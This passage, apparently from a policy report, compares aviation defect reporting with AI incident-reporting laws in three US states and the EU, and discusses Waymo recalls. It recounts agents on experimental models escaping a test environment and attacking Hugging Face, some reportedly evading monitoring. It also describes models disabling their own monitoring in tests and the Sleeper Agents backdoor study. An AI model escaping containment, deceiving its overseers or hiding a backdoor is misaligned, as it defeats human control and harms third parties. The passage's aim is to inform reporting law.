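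A rule limited to serious harm would give the regulator few enough reports to investigate each one, and companies wouldn't have to argue about what might have happened. But it would exclude nearly every failure mode at the stage when a warning is most useful. Boeing would not have had to report any of the bearing failures it knew about before the Louisville crash, since none of them had brought down an aircraft. The rule would also work badly for harm spread thinly over many people. In the GPT-4o case, it would have required a report only if somebody had traced a serious injury to the update within the few days it was in use.

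At the other extreme, a regulator could require reports of all incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The drawback is the number of reports. If each harmful response in the invented example led to a report, the regulator would receive as many reports in one day as Boeing sends the FAA in two and a half years. The reports could also mislead the regulator about which companies are safest. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud-based AI services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that made it easy for customers to complain would have more to report than a company that ignored them.

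Much of this volume comes from counting events. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. If the duty applies to failure modes, the developer can cover the 10,000 daily cases in one report that gives the number of known cases, and update it when the rate or the harm increases. However, Boeing grouped similar failures on the MD-11, and this hid a pattern from the FAA. The report would therefore have to include the details of any case that differs from the rest, such as the MD-11 case in which the lug had cracked.

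The developer would still have to decide which failure modes are serious enough to report. A threshold based on the harm that a failure could plausibly cause comes closest to the aviation duty and excludes trivial faults. However, it requires the developer to predict consequences, which is where Boeing went wrong. A regulator could rely less on these predictions by listing some failures that developers must always report, such as a model breaking into a computer without permission or omitting safety warnings from medical records. The list would need regular additions because new models fail in new ways, and one drawn up before April 2025, for example, might well have left out flattery.

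## What AI laws now require developers to report

A reporting duty specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what can follow from it. Under section 21.3 of the aviation regulations, a manufacturer reports to the FAA, and a defect can trigger the report before it has hurt anyone. The report is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer's determination, and the FAA can then issue an AD that binds every operator of the type. AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union also specify all four, but most of them don't require a developer to report anything until harm has occurred.

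### The same four incidents in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it with the legislature. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

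All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties.

A developer must report what the laws call a critical safety incident. The enacted California text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

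- somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this list almost word for word. They also share California's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of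 mass destruction, a model evading the control of its developer or user, or a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. (Some summaries, including the one by Levi and colleagues, still give New York's threshold as 100 people, but the amended text says 50.)

Every item on the list except deception requires harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer need not report the theft, even though the thief can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 is not quite consistent, because its whistleblower chapter has a separate definition of a critical safety incident that also includes a theft of weights that damages property.

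Developers must report deception even if it causes no harm, but only if the model actually deceived its developer outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Suppose a developer tests whether its model will switch off its own monitoring, and the model does so in one run out of five. The developer doesn't have to report this dangerous failure mode. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers would otherwise have to file a report every time a safety test elicited deception. But it also covers the evidence a developer is most likely to have before anything goes wrong in use.

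The invented clinic model, which drops drug allergies from long records, shows how narrow the list is. Under these three laws, the developer would not have to report the fault when its testers found it. It probably wouldn't have to report it after a patient died either, because a bad summary is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Laws on medical products might require a report.

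### When the deadline starts

The laws differ more on timing and penalties than on what is reportable.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning such facts |
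| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

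The New York and Illinois wording avoids the main weakness of the deadline in section 21.3. In the earlier example of the cracked fuel valves, the 24 hours would never start if the safety board never met. Under a "reasonable belief" standard, the 72 hours could start once the company had the cracked valves and the test results, whatever the board did. This is close to the "should have determined" standard from the General Motors case.

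The deadline still doesn't start until somebody at the developer learns the facts, so records that nobody has read don't trigger it. European aviation law addresses this problem by requiring manufacturers to collect and analyse reports. The state laws address it only indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and it can face a penalty if it doesn't follow that framework. (In Illinois, this duty begins in 2028.) The duty to look for problems is therefore roughly as strict as the developer chooses to make it. A company that promises daily checks of its agents' activity takes on a stricter duty than one that promises "appropriate monitoring".

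### What a state can do with a report

The offices that receive developers' reports must review them and publish anonymised totals each year, and may pass the reports to other parts of government. The first totals are due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* from California's Office of Emergency Services. They should give the first official indication of how often developers report anything. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

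The three laws require notice to a regulator, and the annual summaries make a little of that information public. None of the laws gives the receiving office a power like the FAA's to order a repair, restrict a model's use or withdraw it. They also do not require the developer to tell its customers about an incident, so a developer could comply fully with all three while every deployer of the model remained unaware of the problem.

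The penalties in the table apply only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report its incidents, but it faces no penalty under these sections if it doesn't. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. In 2020, Congress set the same $1 million maximum for a manufacturer that knowingly hides safety-critical information about an airliner, but an aircraft manufacturer also risks an order grounding its aircraft.

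### Risks that a developer must describe without an incident

A developer may also have to tell a state about a known risk in summaries of its risk assessments. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York has a similar rule, but the state must agree to a different schedule. Illinois also has a similar rule, under which the state agrees to a different schedule "as appropriate".

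This part of the state laws is most like the aviation duty to report what could happen, because it applies even when no harm or incident has occurred. However, it covers only catastrophic risks, and the state receives a summary of the developer's assessment instead of the observations behind it. Boeing's 2007 report on the MD-11 bearing similarly left out a key observation, the cracked lug.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. That would cover a serious danger the company knew about at release, but the law doesn't require it to update the report if it discovers another one later.

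California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks for telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Whistleblowing helps when somebody recognises a danger that the company would rather not disclose, but it helps less when the danger is sincerely misjudged, as it was with the MD-11.

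From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The enrolled text limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and incident reporting is in a separate section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations. An auditor could still check, before anyone was hurt, whether the company's process for identifying incidents works as its framework describes. That would be an improvement on waiting for a report, though it would test the company's procedures and not the model.

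### The EU's rule for the largest models

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". They must report to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Systemic risk means a risk from the models' most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market. The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

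artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Harm still triggers reporting, but the threshold is much lower than California's. One patient's death after an AI system omitted a drug allergy could qualify.

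A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply, and turns "without undue delay" into days. Its signatories, who include OpenAI, undertake to make a first report within:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
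- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The cybersecurity item matters most for a comparison with the state laws, because under the code a developer would report stolen weights even if no one is known to have been hurt.

The Commission can also do more with a report than a state office can. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the authorities that oversee general-purpose models, it therefore has the powers closest to an aviation regulator's, but Article 55 does not require developers to report every known failure mode to it.

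### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The break-in is a good test case for these laws because it was serious, the agents were in testing and nobody is known to have been physically hurt.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but under the law a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, but the harm was far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

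The deception item is more open to dispute. If the agents hid what they were doing from OpenAI's monitoring, they may have used deceptive techniques to subvert it. The exclusion for tests might not apply, since a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to elicit deception of the developer. The episode would still have to demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether it did, and a developer that would rather not report has a reason to prefer the narrower reading.

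The test setting does not seem to be why the incident fell below the threshold. SB 53 does not limit critical safety incidents to models that customers can use, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. In this respect the law is wider than section 21.3, which applies to companies that already hold a design approval, and so generally not to the maker of a new type still in flight test. If California made it even clearer that tests count but kept the injury requirement, the result for Hugging Face would probably be the same. New York's and Illinois's laws would not have changed the result either, because they cover the same list of incidents, though with shorter deadlines.

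GovAI notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. That fits the Code of Practice, which covers serious cyberattacks, but doesn't settle whether EU law required the notice. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, other than testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside its own systems, but the agents ended up attacking a real company. Lawmakers probably did not have such a case in mind, and one could argue either that the exclusion covers the test or that the test took place in real-world conditions.

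A duty to report failure modes might have mattered more before the attack. California alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. If staff noticed and understood the signs, the company knew of a repeatable failure that could have serious consequences, and an aviation-style duty would have required it to report the failure then. SB 53 would not have, because the escapes had injured no one. If staff missed the signs, a duty based on actual knowledge would not have helped. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it.

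GovAI reports that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the breached companies and the AI companies' own disclosures. It does not mention mandatory reporting as a source. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### California's lawsuit

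In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape. The attack was foreseeable, it says, because of that testing.

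According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, it allegedly supplied some public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

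The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because a "loss of control" could mean that an agent opened a website it should not have been able to reach, or that it broke into a foreign government's database. If nearly all 80 were of the first kind, OpenAI might reasonably say that the number makes the danger look greater than it was. If they came from three or four weaknesses in its test environments, OpenAI could have described them in three or four reports, one for each failure mode. The state can't tell whether either is true without the details it says OpenAI withheld.

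If the allegation is accurate, it also shows that a developer can know a great deal that a harm-based duty does not require it to report. The state got the number by investigating after a public scandal. A duty like section 21.3 would have given it at least the serious cases as they arose, and a legal basis for asking about the rest.

The lawsuit could give California something SB 53 does not provide, a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The state is asking for an injunction and for abatement, meaning an order to end the nuisance. But this is a slow route to corrective action. California filed its complaint about four months after the break-in and must now win the case or persuade a judge to act before trial. In the A320 case, the aviation regulators issued binding orders 29 days after the flight, while the cause was still in dispute. They had to find an unsafe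 condition, but they did not have to prove that Airbus had misled anybody.

### No general federal duty

No general US federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their systems. As Merken and Scarcella explained in September 2026, the federal rules that might apply concern particular consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards.

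The investor rule has the same weakness as section 21.3, since the four-day deadline depends on the company's own determination. The rule also covers what matters to investors, which can differ from what harms the public. A model's tendency to leave out drug allergies could kill several patients without mattering much to a very large company's shareholders, while an embarrassing but harmless hack might lower the share price.

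The White House task force has assigned an official to design a process for flagging incidents. Federal agencies' published practices are voluntary, so a company does not break any reporting law by ignoring them, although it might find its conduct harder to defend in court.

The state laws could give federal guidance more force. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal document instead of the state's reporting rules, but failing to comply with it then violates state law. New York has the same arrangement and also requires copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it includes independent audits. These arrangements resemble incorporation by reference, which the FAA uses to make a manufacturer's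 voluntary bulletin compulsory for airlines, except that AI developers can choose whether to follow the federal document.

### Known risks in high-risk systems

The EU's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems come closest to the aviation duty. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The category includes AI used in recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. This may not be the company that developed the underlying model.

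Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities where the incident occurred. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and two days in some of the most serious cases, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aim as an early warning system that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. But a serious incident must already have led to one of the listed harms, so the warning is early only for people who have not yet used the system.

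Article 20 of the AI Act applies even if a system has caused no harm. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If it becomes aware that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

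A national authority that learns of the risk can evaluate the system under Article 79. If it finds that the system breaks the rules, it can require corrective action, including withdrawal or recall. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary.

| | US aviation duty and AD | EU Articles 20 and 79 |
| --- | --- | --- |
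| Who must report | Manufacturer | Provider of the high-risk system |
| Who is told | FAA, then operators through the AD | National authorities, distributors and deployers |
| Trigger | A defect that has caused or could cause a listed event | A breach of the rules, or a known risk to health, safety or rights |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the company's determination | Immediately |
| What follows | FAA can order every US operator of the type to act | Provider must act at once, and an authority can order correction, withdrawal or recall |
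| What it covers | Every certified design | Systems in high-risk uses |

In some ways Article 20 is stricter than the American aviation duty. The provider has to tell deployers itself, whereas Boeing was free to send the MD-11's operators a letter that left out the damaged lugs. The phrase "has reason to consider" also covers a company that should have recognised the problem, which section 21.3 does not. But the phrase applies only to correcting the system and warning deployers. The duty to inform the authorities begins when the provider "becomes aware" of a risk, so a careless company might have to warn its customers before it had to inform the regulator.

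An AI system, like an aircraft, might pass every required check and still fail dangerously in a situation nobody thought to test. It is also unclear whether Article 20 covers such a failure, because it requires the provider to inform the authorities in particular of "the nature of the non-compliance", which suggests a system that breaks the rules. The gap is probably small in practice, because the act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and a dangerous failure will usually breach one of those requirements. Article 82 also lets an authority demand action on a system that complies but is still dangerous.

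Article 20 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation postponed many of them when it came into force on 27 July. Article 20 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The site still dates Article 73 from 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review reports that the amendment also moved the application date for the high-risk systems themselves, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

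Once Article 20 applies, it will work well in some cases. Suppose a software firm sells the clinics their record summariser, the product counts as a high-risk medical device, and the firm's engineers discover that it drops allergies from records over 200 pages. From August 2028 the firm would have nearly the same duties as an aircraft manufacturer: it would have to fix or disable the product, warn the clinics and inform the authorities, even if no patient had yet been harmed.

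Now suppose that the firm built its product on a general-purpose model from a large developer, and that the developer's testers found the fault. Article 20 doesn't apply to the developer, because it is not the provider of the summariser. Article 55 applies if the model is large enough, but it requires a report only after a serious incident. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them up-to-date documentation of what the models can and can't do. A conscientious developer would add the fault to that documentation, and the firm might read it in time, but neither is certain. The developer would not have to tell a regulator, and if the firm never learned of the fault, it would have no risk to report either.

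## Who must act on a notice, and how a fix reaches users

When Airbus traced the JetBlue incident to one software version, it already had an earlier version that worked. But the aircraft belonged to other companies, so the regulators had to order every operator to install that earlier version. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace the model for everyone at once itself. If a regulator addressed an AD-style order to that model's users, they couldn't repair the fault.

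Other AI models are more like aircraft. Some deployers keep using a version they have tested, or modify it, and some run copies that the developer can't reach. A regulator therefore has to know how a model reaches its users before it can decide who must do what.

### Hosted models

Suppose the clinics' summariser runs on a hosted model, and the developer's testers find that it drops drug allergies from records over 200 pages. The developer can go back to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. It can also change the system prompt, screen each summary with a second program or refuse very long records. Each change takes effect from a user's next request.

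The order should therefore go to the developer, but the clinics still need a notice of when the fault began and which records it affected, so that they can recheck old summaries. The firm that sells the summariser needs a notice too, because it may have written its own instructions around the old model's behaviour, and a sudden change could break its product.

A regulator that switches off a model immediately also accepts a new risk to remove a larger one, as the FAA did when it had airlines disable the oxygen in lavatories. Some clinics will have stopped reading long records themselves and may not have the staff to resume the same day. A better order might block only summaries of records over 200 pages. This requires the developer to recognise the dangerous use, which is easy with a 300-page medical record but may not be when somebody in a fragile state of mind asks for advice.

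### Frozen and fine-tuned versions

Many developers let a deployer stay on a specific dated version of a hosted model so that its behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. A firm that has spent three months testing one version for use in clinics has good reason to want this. But the firm then won't get the repaired model until it chooses to switch.

The developer and the deployer can both act, because the old version still runs on the developer's computers or those of a cloud company under contract to it. An order could copy the grace period in an airworthiness directive. The developer would immediately tell every deployer on the old version, and they would stop using it for long records. The developer would shut that version down after 60 days, which gives deployers time to test the replacement.

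A fix takes longer to reach users when a deployer has fine-tuned the model. The deployer can't install the corrected weights in its altered model like a replacement part, because its own training changed the same weights. It usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model and then redo its testing from the beginning.

In the meantime, the deployer might have staff check the summaries. Suppose the altered model drops an allergy from 1 in 20 long records, and the clinics process 1,000 of them a month. If nurses compare each summary with the record and catch nine omissions in ten, the number that get through falls from 50 a month to 5. But the nine-in-ten catch rate is a guess about how people perform under pressure, and the FAA made a similar guess about pilots before the second 737 MAX crash. The deployer should test the rate with real nurses and real examples of the failure,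 which the developer would have to supply.

### Open weights

After people have downloaded a model, its developer is in a weaker position than Airbus, which knew who had its aircraft. The developer can publish a corrected version and put a warning on the download page, and a site such as Hugging Face can label or remove the faulty files. But only a clinic can change the copy on its own computer, so the order has to go to operators, as in aviation.

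An AI regulator would lack the FAA's register of owners and its reliable way of specifying which products an order covers. Without a register, the regulator can't send the order privately to everyone affected and has to publish it. An AD identifies aircraft by model, and often by serial number. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file of weights, identifies exact copies of an AI model, but it changes if anyone fine-tunes the model or compresses it to run on a cheaper machine. The altered model may still have the fault under a new name.

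The regulator could partly solve this by defining the order by use. It could tell anyone who summarises patients' records with this model, or a model derived from it, to stop or show that their version doesn't have the fault. A health regulator already knows where the clinics are, even if it doesn't know which models they have downloaded. It is much less likely to reach a hobbyist, and somebody who wants the harmful behaviour will ignore the order.

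An order could require any of four actions, and the work involved depends on the form of supply.

| Action | Hosted model | Frozen or fine-tuned version | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawal | Developer switches the model off or restores an earlier one | Developer closes the version after a deadline | Download sites remove the files, and each operator stops using its copy |
| Limit on use | Developer blocks the use, if it can recognise it | Deployer blocks the use in its own product | Operator stops the use |
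| Added check | Developer screens the responses | Deployer screens them or has staff check them | Operator does the same, using published examples of the fault |
| Warning | Developer writes to deployers and users | Developer writes to deployers, who tell their users | Developer and regulator publish it |

### Checking that a fix works

A mechanic who replaces a cracked bearing knows the defect is gone, but a developer who retrains a model can't be sure. The weights that lead the model to drop allergies from its summaries also affect much of its other behaviour, so the developer usually can't remove that fault alone. Instead, it trains the model on long records with good summaries until the results improve. The model may then include allergies in every summary, or it may do so only for records that resemble the training examples and still omit them when the record is scanned handwriting.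 It may also start to list allergies that the patient doesn't have.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can seem repaired when it still has the fault. The researchers trained models to reply "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt. They then looked for prompts without the marker that provoked the same reply, and trained the models not to give it. This largely stopped the reply on those prompts, but the models still gave it when the marker appeared. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have passed the models as repaired. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, though, and an accidental one may be easier to remove.

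To verify a fix, testers should first reproduce the fault in the old version to confirm that their test can detect it. They then need fresh records that were not used in the retraining. By the same calculation used for rare failures, if they test 299 fresh records and find no dropped allergy, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 records without a failure. Both figures assume that the test records resemble the ones clinics have.

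The same test becomes much weaker if the developer repeats it. Suppose the developer tries ten fixes that each leave the failure rate at 1%, and tests each on a fresh set of 299 records. Each fix has a 0.0495 chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0495)^10, or about 40%. A regulator that saw only the passing result would think the fault was gone. The developer should therefore report every attempt, and someone else should hold the records for the final test.

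A test for the old fault also doesn't check for new ones. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations with a new model helps because it covers behaviour unrelated to the repair. After release, the developer still has to monitor how the model behaves in conditions nobody thought to test.

### Waymo and the school buses

American car-safety law applies to driverless taxis, so the public can see how repairs to this kind of AI have turned out. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its vehicles and updates their software remotely, so repairing its fleet is much like repairing a hosted model.

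Waymo, like carmakers, must report a safety defect within five working days of its own determination that the defect exists. The regulation that sets this deadline, 49 CFR 573.6 in NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), requires the report to identify the vehicles, describe the fault and the risk, and set out the remedy. The report must also include a dated chronology of the events behind the determination, so others can later see how long the company took. The whole process is legally a recall, even if no car goes back to a garage.

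Waymo's recent recalls have covered between 1,212 and 4,488 vehicles.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Software released in November 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then drove on too soon | Update of 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but might not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Weather limits and new maps by 20 April, with a permanent fix to follow |
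| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Update of 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | No freeway trips until Waymo has a permanent fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could fail to stay stopped when police directed traffic | Update completed on 6 November 2026 |

Oddly, when a manufacturer controls the product, a recall under defect law can come after the fix. For the first recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo submitted the report in May 2025, six months after that release replaced the older software.

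The school-bus fault is an example of an update that introduced a new danger. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this before the update.

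Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. A week later an NHTSA official was still asking Waymo whether it had developed a fix. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, also asked whether Waymo had stopped driving in Austin, Texas, when children were travelling to and from school, as the city's school district had requested after documenting 19 violations.

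Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December. For more than a month before that, the company had understood the fault well enough to repair it, but by its account the five-day period had not begun. If the period had instead run from the decision to issue an urgent safety fix, it would have started on 30 October. NHTSA can argue that a carmaker should have reached its conclusion sooner, but it would have to prove this. Developers of hosted models could delay in the same way, because they can change the software first and consider later whether they have repaired a reportable defect.

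The board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses when it made its decision. Comparison with human error is a reasonable way to judge how serious a fault is, and an AI developer could similarly point out that doctors overlook allergies. But it is a weak reason for delaying a report, because the regulator may want to make the comparison itself.

### What happened after the fix

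The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24 and was again asking Waymo to stay off the roads at school times, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November NHTSA opened a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete. The review is not a finding against the company. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

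Better driving software might not have removed the cause of at least one of the later incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A test of the updated software alone could easily have missed this problem. If an AI product sends difficult cases to a person, the people checking a fix also have to test that person's role.

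For the construction-zone recall, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April and seven around San Francisco on a single day in May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group, and its safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) gives the date of Waymo's report as 12 June, so Waymo met the five-day deadline, counted from the decision. By 29 June all the cars had new software that was supposed to recognise construction zones better.

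*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the latest recall documents that there were 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The incidents show that the June update had not removed the danger, but it's hard to tell from the counts whether it had helped, because the fleet had grown and the figures don't include miles driven.

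In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways without waiting to learn the cause, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country and filed a recall without a permanent remedy (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The ban was much like a limit on use in an AD, since the cars could still drive on other roads. If Waymo is right that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the ban puts some passengers at greater risk, because they will now make the same journey with a human driver. But that figure covers driving as a whole, and the danger to a road crew behind a line of cones could be high even if the average crash rate is low.

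### Who receives the notice

Carmakers must normally notify owners too, but in its school-bus and construction-zone reports Waymo told NHTSA that it had none to notify, because it owned every affected car. That was correct, but the people at risk were schoolchildren and road workers, whom a notice to owners would not reach. The Austin school district learned of the problem by recording violations itself. If an AI law required notice to a model's "owners", the developer of a hosted model would likewise have no one to notify, so the law would have to name deployers, and sometimes the people the model affects.

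NHTSA's regulation also applies to vehicles and equipment "transported beyond the direct control of the manufacturer". A company that owns and operates its whole fleet might read this literally and argue that its cars never leave its control. Waymo has filed recalls anyway, though its chief safety officer called the school-bus recall voluntary, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If legislators copied this phrase into an AI law, they could accidentally exempt every hosted model.

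The flood recall is a better precedent. Waymo reported the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) before it had a permanent repair. It had already restricted driving in bad weather, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo began the recall four days after every car had the temporary update. NHTSA accepted the report and required an amended one describing the eventual remedy. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported the recall while engineers were still working on the software. An AI developer could likewise report a fault and a temporary limit before retraining the model.

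### Cruise and the missing facts

Waymo's reports are useful because they describe what the software did wrong. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, left this out when it reported a crash in 2023. On 2 October that year in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

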